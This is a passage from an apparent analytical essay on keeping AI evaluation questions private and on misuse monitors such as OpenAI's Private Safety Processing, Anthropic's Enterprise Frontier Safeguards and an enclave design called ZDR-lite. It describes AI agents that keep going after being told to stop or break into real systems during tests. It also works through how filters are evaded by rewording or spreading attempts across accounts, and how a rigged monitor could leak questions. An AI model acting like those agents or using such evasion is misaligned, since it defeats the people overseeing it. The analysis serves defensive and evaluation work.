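| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. But the three Tier 4 rows use the same 48 problems, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, and the held-out problems may be easier. Testing a model from a developer with no access to FrontierMath would show whether they are. On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

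The comparison rules out wholesale memorisation but would miss a moderate effect. The smaller group on Tiers 1–3 has only 53 problems, so the gap has a standard error of almost 8 points, and inflation of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, but not the solutions. And if practice on one half of a benchmark raises scores on the other half, as it did with MuSR, both groups' scores would rise and the gap would not reveal the inflation. ARC Prize Foundation's comparison of public and semi-private scores has the same weakness.

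One of GPT-5.4 Pro's successes shows that a problem can lose its value without any leak. The model solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the paper existed.

### A mathematician's prompts

The closest thing to a public dispute over logged queries concerns research rather than a test. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent months studying the equations of fluid flow with several AI models, and Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used smooth forces, and on 15 August they had obtained a similar result for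 the simpler Euler equations.

Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster thought hardly anyone else was following this approach and called OpenAI's use of it "a bright red flag". He had asked the company whether its model had access to his Codex sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and accuses no one, but he wants an independent investigation.

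OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It assigned separate groups of AI agents to the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those that allow an outside force, so its agents would have tried forcing without any hint from Buckmaster's drafts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models.

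A day later the company made a stronger claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI told the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise. The two statements can both be true, though we have only OpenAI's word for either. The later one covers the most important period, that of the 15 August breakthrough, but the pair had been working for most of a year, and only the weaker statement covers the earlier months.

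The proofs don't settle the question. OpenAI says they differ significantly. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said the company reached its Euler solution by entirely different means, while its Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. But two groups building on the same published work could easily arrive at similar methods. It's also unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under business terms, which restrict training, or as an ordinary consumer.

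So the dispute is not a documented case of training on private queries, but it is relevant to evaluators for two reasons. First, OpenAI initially said publicly that it could not exclude an influence, so a developer asked whether an evaluator's questions were used in training may not give a clear reply either. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, complains that AI companies don't explain what using data to "improve model performance" means in practice. Second, OpenAI says a rumour alone led it to set thousands of agents to work on the right subject. A developer that learns only the topic of a test, from its safety labels or its staff's conversations, could write its own practice questions.

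### Using questions once or renewing them

If secrecy is so hard to guarantee, evaluators might do better to design tests that don't need it for long. Scale AI's rule is the simplest version. By default, a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. After that, the developer could have logged the questions, so its later models don't qualify. Scale AI makes exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk is low, and shows those scores in grey with a note about the risk.

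The rule makes logs nearly useless for cheating, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust anyone's deletion policy. However, the evaluator has to write more questions. If a developer releases four models a year, the virology evaluator needs four sets of 500 questions to test them all, though it can use the same four sets with other developers. Comparisons between models are also less precise when the models answer different questions. If each model scores about 50 percent on its own set, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even when the two sets are equally hard. Scale AI's exception suggests that the rule is difficult to follow strictly, because the public most wants to see results for the new model from a company that has already had the prompts. MLCommons followed a similar principle when it chose unused AILuminate prompts for Google's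 enclave pilot.

Other tests draw on material that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included old software flaws, so it built a version of a hacking test from flaws from the previous three months. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. Epoch AI has published a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key for a developer to steal. Once people publish solutions, Epoch can drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

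A computer program can also generate fresh items for each test, but this helps less than it seems to. The near-copies that raised Olmo 3's MuSR score by 20 points included newly generated stories built on the same plan as the originals. A model trained on last year's generated questions has in effect practised for this year's. The same applies to single-use questions if the same experts keep writing them in the same style. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one, because a gain on only one suggests that the model has learned that test's format.

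These remedies suit subjects that constantly produce new material, such as software flaws, programming tasks and mathematics. They also suit tests whose questions take little work to write. They work poorly for dangerous biology, because the steps for growing a particular virus don't change every three months and only a few experts can write good questions about them. An agentic test that takes months to build is also too much work to discard after one use. And a question that a government considers secret is still unsafe to reveal after the test.

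### Testing without telling the developer

An evaluator can also test a model through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. The developer then can't prepare for the test, and finds it harder to serve the tester a special version of the model. Consumer groups do the same when they buy products in shops to test them. The method only works if the developer doesn't recognise the questions, and simple algebra shows how much the results depend on this.

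Suppose a model gives customers a harmful answer to a share *t* of dangerous questions. The developer recognises a share *r* of the evaluator's questions, and makes sure that the model gives a harmful answer to only a share *c* of those. The evaluator then measures a rate *M*:

*M* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*t*

If the developer recognises every question, *r* is 1 and *M* equals *c*, regardless of the rate customers get. An honest developer whose model had the rate *c* would produce the same results, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart, no matter how many questions it asks or how well it chooses them. Partial recognition is nearly as misleading. If the true rate is 40 percent and the developer recognises 80 percent of the questions and holds the rate on those to 5 percent, the evaluator measures 12 percent. Asking more questions would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't correct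 the error.

If the evaluator can set an upper limit on *r*, it can still set one on the true rate. Since *c* can't be less than zero, *t* can't be more than *M*/(1 − *r*). If the evaluator measures 12 percent and is confident that the developer recognised no more than half the questions, the true rate is at most 24 percent, apart from sampling error. Disguising the questions better tightens this limit, while asking more of them only reduces sampling error. The evaluator can spread its questions over several accounts, mix them with ordinary requests and vary the wording. It should also use questions the developer has never received, because even one earlier test under the evaluator's own name would let the developer match the text.

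Cheating also has a drawback for the developer, which will sometimes mistake a customer for a tester. If its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary requests, 10,000 out of 10 million would get the altered model. On a benchmark of ability, these mistakes could be expensive, since the developer would have to give those customers extra computing power. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the altered model only refuses more often, and few customers ask about growing pathogens, so hardly anyone would complain.

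An evaluator who tests unannounced also gives up most of the other protections. The account has ordinary retention terms unless the evaluator applies for better ones, and applying may reveal the test. The public model's safeguards stay on, so the evaluator learns what customers can get out of the model rather than what it could answer without safeguards. Several hundred questions about pathogens could lead the developer to close the account.

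For these reasons, the method works best as a check on an announced test. An evaluator could run its full benchmark openly, then send a small sample of new, harmless-looking questions of the same difficulty through accounts the developer doesn't know about. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, customers may be getting a different model from the one tested. Enclaves and encryption don't provide this check.

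### Letting everyone see the test

Some critics of private testing think secrecy is a large part of the problem. An outsider can't tell whether a hidden question is wrong, ambiguous or biased towards one company's model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators, which it defines as organizations that hide some or all of how they test models. Its examples include Scale AI, which keeps its prompts private, and Chatbot Arena, where the public judges the models.

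FrontierMath gives these critics good evidence. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of faulty problems at 42 percent. Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024, so people had been comparing models on it for a year and a half. Errors on this scale may have distorted the scores more than any plausible leak. They also affect Epoch's comparison of exposed and held-out problems, which used the old version.

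Publishing the problems would probably have exposed many of the errors sooner, because thousands of mathematicians could have checked the problems, but it would also have put the problems into the next models' training data. Epoch found the errors without publishing the test, so the owner of a private benchmark can get much of the benefit by paying for a thorough review under a confidentiality agreement. The owner can also publish a sample, as Epoch has done with 12 of its problems, and release the rest after replacing them.

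Fully open tests make the most sense when knowing the questions doesn't help much. Epoch's unsolved problems are one example, at least until someone solves them. Another is a test of whether a model refuses clearly described requests, if the evaluator also tries its own wordings. The evaluator can't safely publish the virology test's questions, because they could help someone plan a real attack. It could still publish its method, its scoring rules and some harmless examples, and let a second institute review the questions in private.

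### An experiment that would settle it

Much of this disagreement persists because nobody outside the developers knows how often logged queries reach training. An evaluator could find out by sending marked items and looking for them later. It would invent 4,000 facts, such as four-digit catalogue numbers for nonexistent virus samples, and divide them at random into four groups of 1,000. It would send one group through an API account with zero data retention, one through an account with standard 30-day retention, and one through a consumer account that allows training. It would keep the last group to itself.

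When the developer released its next models, the evaluator would ask them for all 4,000 numbers. A model that had never seen the numbers would guess each one correctly about once in 10,000 attempts, so a group should produce about 0.1 correct answers. Three or more correct answers from one group would happen by chance only about once in 6,500 trials. If they came from the group with zero data retention, the developer would need to explain the result.

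A result of zero would be harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a few copies of a text hardly affect a model's answers, so the evaluator should send each fact many times, or ask the developer for the probabilities the model assigns to the correct digits. The consumer group shows whether the method works. If the model has learned nothing even from an account that allowed training, a result of zero for the other groups is little evidence that their data was kept out of training. The developer may have filtered odd-looking numbers out of its training data, or used only a small sample of its chats.

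Marked items would show whether queries reach training, but not how much they would raise a model's score on a real test. Only a developer could measure that on a large model. It could take a retired benchmark, train one version of the model with the old queries in its data and another without them, and publish both scores along with the number of copies of the queries it used. The evaluator should choose the benchmark and withhold part of it, so that the result also shows how much the exposure inflates scores on questions the model has never seen.

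## Can misuse be caught without reading the queries?

Evaluators could ask for much more privacy if developers could detect misuse without having staff read the queries. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system in late summer 2026 that they say can do this. Both systems keep the developer's employees away from the text, but the developer's software still reads it. Both companies had customers like banks in mind rather than evaluators, whose most sensitive tests look like misuse.

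### Why checking one request at a time falls short

A developer that stores nothing can still run a filter on each request as it arrives. But an attacker can reword a blocked request until one version gets through. If each version independently has a 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 500 passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent.

| Chance that one version passes | Chance of success in 20 tries | Chance of success in 500 tries |
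|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

The calculation probably overstates the danger, because versions of the same request resemble each other, so a filter that catches one is likely to catch others. If all 500 always passed or failed together, the attacker's chance would stay at 1 percent. Real attacks fall between these extremes, and attackers can raise their chance by making the versions more varied.

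The table also shows that stopping an attacker after 20 tries helps more than making the filter ten times better. A developer can stop the attacker without storing any text, by counting each account's blocked requests. Anthropic already keeps its safety classifiers' results, even for customers with zero data retention. In June, when it began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models, Anthropic cited the repeated-attempts attack. That attack is therefore a weaker argument for keeping prompts than it first appears. The argument is stronger if the attacker spreads the 500 tries over 25 accounts, because no single account then looks unusual.

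Counting doesn't help when every step of an attack looks harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. A filter might reasonably pass both. Real attacks have continued from one session to the next. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations, which Anthropic had documented in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

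To recognise such a pattern, a monitor has to compare new requests with old ones, so someone has to store the old ones. Someone other than the developer could do this, and the monitor could be automated.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. If the virology evaluator used it with zero data retention, OpenAI's model would answer question 212 as usual, and the stored text would stay on infrastructure that the evaluator controls. OpenAI's automated systems would examine the text alongside related requests. If they found signs of misuse, the evaluator would receive the full alert, and OpenAI would receive only its category and severity. OpenAI would use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff would not see the text.

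OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

In either version, software has to decrypt text before scanning it, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out. If this happens on the customer's machines, the customer can watch what the monitor sends out. If it happens on OpenAI's machines, the customer has to trust that nothing else there can read the decrypted text. OpenAI's preview doesn't specify whose machines will be used.

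Secure enclaves are one possible answer. Sai Deep Tetali leads Private Stack, OpenAI's privacy technology team. The abstract of Tetali's talk in *Improving Safety with Privacy* proposes using encryption, enclaves and attestation to support safety checks without routine human access. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The abstract doesn't mention Private Safety Processing, so it shows what OpenAI is exploring, not necessarily what it has built.

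A technical white paper should answer some of these questions. OpenAI planned to publish one in September and start rolling out the system the same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It is unclear whether either has happened.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened it as a public beta in November. After Claude answered question 212, the question and the answer would go to storage that the evaluator rents from Amazon or Google, and the evaluator could encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems would analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says they look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, among other things.

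When the system detects possible misuse, it creates a report called a Safety Case, with no prompts or responses in it. The customer's security staff can collect the report from their storage or through an API. They then investigate the case themselves, which *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the text once it reaches the customer's storage, and none of their staff can review it.

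Anthropic also promises not to train models or classifiers on this text. This is an improvement for evaluators, because the June rule seemed to let Anthropic tune its safety filters on the test questions.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves its environment. An evaluator using either service relies on Amazon or Google to operate the monitor as described.

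Customers have to turn on EFS's storage, encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so an evaluator that moved its data to its own storage but didn't turn on the automated review might still leave Anthropic's reviewers with access. Once EFS is fully in force, the API refuses new batch jobs, so an evaluator can't use one to leave a whole test set on Anthropic's servers by mistake. But Anthropic doesn't promise to block every feature that EFS doesn't cover, such as file uploads. An evaluator that uses its own encryption key also loses the option that forces the most capable models to answer in a fixed format, which is awkward for a script designed to read a single letter.

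Anthropic's documentation allows the company to keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR", and it doesn't explicitly exempt EFS. Keeping copies would contradict the purpose of the new system, so the exception probably covers only the older arrangements. But an evaluator whose questions are nearly all about pathogens needs Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

### A monitor whose scope both sides can check

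Customers of either company have to trust the developer about what its monitor looks for. A program that searches conversations for bioweapons work could search them for benchmark questions if someone changed its instructions, and the customer might never know. A proposal called ZDR-lite would prevent this by making both sides sign the instructions. It works as follows:

1. The developer and the customer agree on a plan that lists what the monitor may look for, which programs it may run and what form its answers take. Both sign it.
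2. A secure enclave creates a pair of keys. It publishes one with its attestation report and keeps the other, which can decrypt data, inside.
3. The developer encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read.
4. When the developer wants to check the traffic, it sends the encrypted conversations into the enclave with a question, such as whether the account is trying to make a biological weapon. The enclave rejects any question outside the plan.
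5. An open-weight language model in the enclave reads the decrypted conversations and answers. Only the agreed answer comes out, and the plan can limit it to yes or no.

The last step strictly limits how much can leak, because a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and English text carries roughly one bit per letter. Even a monitor rigged to steal the test would need about 600 answers to pass on one 600-letter question, which would take more than 11 years at one check a week. A developer could learn the subject of a test much sooner, since a single answer could confirm that an account was asking about viruses.

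Alerts with a category and a severity level can carry more information. If there were 20 categories and five levels (invented figures), each alert could carry up to 6.6 bits, and a dishonest monitor could smuggle out about five questions in 500 alerts. Both limits apply only if nothing except the answer leaves the monitor. A company running its own monitor can only promise this, but an enclave running software that both sides have checked can provide evidence of it.

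ZDR-lite has weaknesses of its own. The developer still holds the logs, which could be read by anyone who extracted the enclave's keys with a physical attack like TEE.fail. The model that reads the logs is public, so an attacker can practise on a copy until some wording fools it. The proposal suggests choosing at random among several models, so that a trick has to work on all of them, and letting each side add a filter that the other can't inspect. Its designers have built a prototype that runs in a real enclave, but it isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried.

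| | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What reads the text | What comes out, and who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or a cloud company | Anthropic or the cloud company, with customer keys as an option | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases | Flagged conversations, to the reviewers |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer | OpenAI's software | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI |
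| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | Automated systems run by Anthropic or a cloud company | Safety Case without prompts or responses, to the customer |
| ZDR-lite | The developer, in encrypted form | The enclave | An open-weight model following a signed plan | The agreed answer, to the developer |

### When the customer is an evaluator

It isn't clear that evaluators can use either company's system. OpenAI offers its version to eligible enterprise and API customers. Anthropic has applicants fill in a form to check their eligibility, but its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that submitting the form doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic names Wells Fargo, Comcast and Mastercard among the organizations that helped with the design, but no evaluators. Neither company has identified an evaluator that uses its system.

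Suppose Anthropic accepted the virology evaluator. The 500 questions would probably set off alerts within minutes, and the evaluator would know that nearly all of them were false alarms. Even with those false alarms, if a thief used the evaluator's key to add 20 questions, the evaluator could find them by checking its stored traffic against its script's record. It might not even need the text of the questions, because a developer has to count requests to bill for them, and a bill for 520 requests when the script sent 500 would expose the theft.

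The system is much weaker if the evaluator itself is careless or dishonest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts. A bank has a strong incentive to catch an employee who misuses its account. At a small nonprofit, the person who reads the alerts may work beside the researcher who caused them, and may know that the whole organization could lose access if they report a colleague. The UK AI Security Institute published an account of its own embarrassing incident, but a developer can't count on every evaluator to do the same.

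Both systems are also supposed to catch AI agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop, and Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit software flaws to enter external systems. In a hacking test, though, the evaluator has told the model to exploit software flaws. When Claude breaks into a server, a monitor has to determine whether the server belongs to the test, and the transcript may not show this. When Claude models gained access to real systems during earlier tests, for instance, their instructions described the environment as a simulation. If the evaluator's machines blocked every network address outside a permitted list, no classifier would be needed to make this distinction.

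Another problem with OpenAI's design is that OpenAI learns the category of each alert. It would learn little new from this if the evaluator had announced a biology test, but several hundred biology alerts from one account would reveal an unannounced one. If severity levels depend on how fully the model answered, 500 of them could also give OpenAI a rough idea of the score before the evaluator published it.

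OpenAI can also use the alerts to suspend an account. A customer that appeals can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI, and for an evaluator the most relevant information is its test questions. The questions would then stay private only until the first serious dispute, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand on what the evaluator could do.

For most benchmark makers, either system would still be better than a developer's ordinary logs. An engineer looking for realistic training prompts would find no readable archive of test questions on the developer's servers, which removes the most likely route to accidental contamination. Either system protects against deliberate cheating about as well as zero data retention does. The developer's machines have to read each question to answer it and may read it again to check for misuse, and a dishonest developer could alter the software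 that does either.

### Showing good conduct without showing the questions

Evaluators could reassure developers in other ways than by letting them read the queries. The simplest is a written scope that sets out the topics, model version, dates, permitted network addresses and expected number of requests. A monitor can check most of these without understanding the questions. OpenAI has recently written similar agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for setting the scope, working in a secure on-site environment and resolving disputes. The on-site environment is probably less suitable for assessors who need to keep their queries from OpenAI than for those who need access to its confidential information.

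Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would also promise not to suspend or sue the evaluator for work within the scope. Expected alerts would then have no consequences, and the evaluator wouldn't have to reveal its questions to get its account back. But the developer would want the promise to lapse if the evaluator went beyond the scope, and a safe harbour gives the developer no way to detect that.

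Accreditation would help. An independent body would examine the evaluator's security, staff and record-keeping before the evaluator gets access to a dangerous model, and the developer could rely on that judgement instead of watching the test. However, an annual examination can't detect a key stolen between examinations, and the cost might exclude small evaluators. Developers also shouldn't control the accrediting body, since they would then be choosing who evaluates them.

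These ideas work better together. An accredited reviewer could read the 500 virology questions, confirm that they stay within the agreed topics, and sign a list of their hashes, the short fingerprints that enclaves also use. The developer's server would hash each question as it arrived and refuse any that wasn't on the list, including the thief's 20 extra questions. The developer would know that someone qualified had approved every question, even though none of its staff had read one. In the notation of Bucknall and colleagues, the developer's required set R_M would contain the reviewer's signature but not the questions, so P_E ∩ R_M would be empty. The server would still process readable text, so the evaluator would also need an enclave or a promise of zero retention.

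A signed list works only if the evaluator can write every request in advance. It can't do that when it tests safeguards by rewording refused questions, or when a model works as an agent and each request depends on the previous result.

#### Logs that stay closed until something goes wrong

For these open-ended tests, the evaluator could keep the full transcript and open it only after an incident. The developer might fear that the evaluator would delete the embarrassing parts first, but a chain of hashes can make such changes detectable. Each time a record *r* passes through, the developer's server combines it with the previous hash and computes a new one:

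*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function, and *h*ₙ depends on every record up to number *n*. The developer keeps only the latest hash, typically 64 characters long, and discards the text. After an incident, the evaluator gives its transcript to an investigator both sides chose beforehand. The investigator recomputes the chain, and if anyone has changed, removed or reordered a record, the final hash won't match the developer's.

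EFS already puts the traffic in the customer's storage, so Anthropic would mainly need to add the hashes and a rule about who can open the logs. Lawyers would also need to review the arrangement. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether logs held by a customer could be obtained in a lawsuit against the developer.

Closed logs have the weakness that nobody opens them until somebody notices an incident. The person who notices doesn't have to be reading prompts at the developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the first warning came from the institute's own security team, and in the case of Anthropic's contractors, it came from an outside tip.

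#### A monitor in the same enclave

A monitor inside the enclave could report misuse while a double-blind test is running. It would read the questions and the model's actions, but the enclave would let out only an agreed signal, such as "stop the test". The evaluator could check what the monitor was able to send, and the developer could check that the evaluator hadn't switched it off.

The developer may not want to show the evaluator its detection rules, since anyone who knows them can evade them. It could redact that part of the code and have the enclave confirm that the hidden part uses only harmless operations, as Trask and colleagues propose for secret model code. Each change to the monitor would alter its fingerprint, so the evaluator would have to approve it again, perhaps in the middle of a test. A monitor in a single test's enclave also couldn't compare the evaluator's traffic with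 that of other accounts. That comparison matters most when a developer doesn't know who its customers are, but in an arranged test the developer knows who the evaluator is.

### The missing measurements

This disagreement continues largely because the companies have published little about how well their monitors work. OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement give no figures for how many attacks their systems catch, how quickly, or how often they raise false alarms.

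Anthropic has tested its checks on dangerous biology more openly. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers, then compared their results with those of its own automated attack system. It aimed for that system to find at least as much as all the participants combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October. It could run a similar contest for EFS by paying outsiders to carry out harmless imitation attacks over several sessions and counting how many the monitor missed.

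The contest should also measure what human reviewers add. Anthropic says they help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. If ten of a million sessions are attacks, a monitor that catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 0.1 percent of innocent sessions would catch nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, so someone has to sort them. An honest customer can probably do this better than the developer, because it knows what its staff were working on. But a dishonest customer would just learn that the monitor had flagged it.

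If software catches nine of ten attacks, reviewers who see only flagged sessions can't find the tenth, but they can learn from the nine how to protect other customers. This may be the best remaining argument for letting a developer's staff read some traffic, because under EFS the customer keeps what it learns unless it chooses to share it. The argument applies less to evaluators, who normally want to publish the weaknesses they find and can describe an attack without handing over the whole test.

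A fair trial would hide 200 imitation attacks in volunteers' traffic and compare three kinds of monitoring: a filter that checks each request separately, an automated monitor that compares requests over time, and the same monitor with human reviewers at the developer. An independent organization would keep the list of attacks. The trial could show an increase in the detection rate from 80 to 90 percent with reviewers, because that difference would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points if the attacks were independent. Some of the volunteers should be evaluators running real dangerous-capability tests, to show whether anyone can spot a thief's questions among hundreds of legitimate ones, and whether the evaluator or the developer does so first.

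If the automated monitor did about as well without reviewers as with them, developers would struggle to justify letting their staff read an evaluator's questions. If the separate filter did nearly as well as both, ordinary zero data retention would be enough. But if reviewers caught many attacks that the software and the customers had dismissed, evaluators who test models without safeguards would have to accept some human inspection. A neutral reviewer could do it instead of the developer.

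Privacy claims need testing too. An outside team could send marked questions through one of these systems and then, acting as one of the developer's engineers, try to recover them from crash reports, temporary copies or the monitor's memory. Recovering even one question would show that storing the logs with the customer isn't enough to keep queries private. A failed search by a skilled team with full access wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, but it would give evaluators better evidence than a company's description of its own system.
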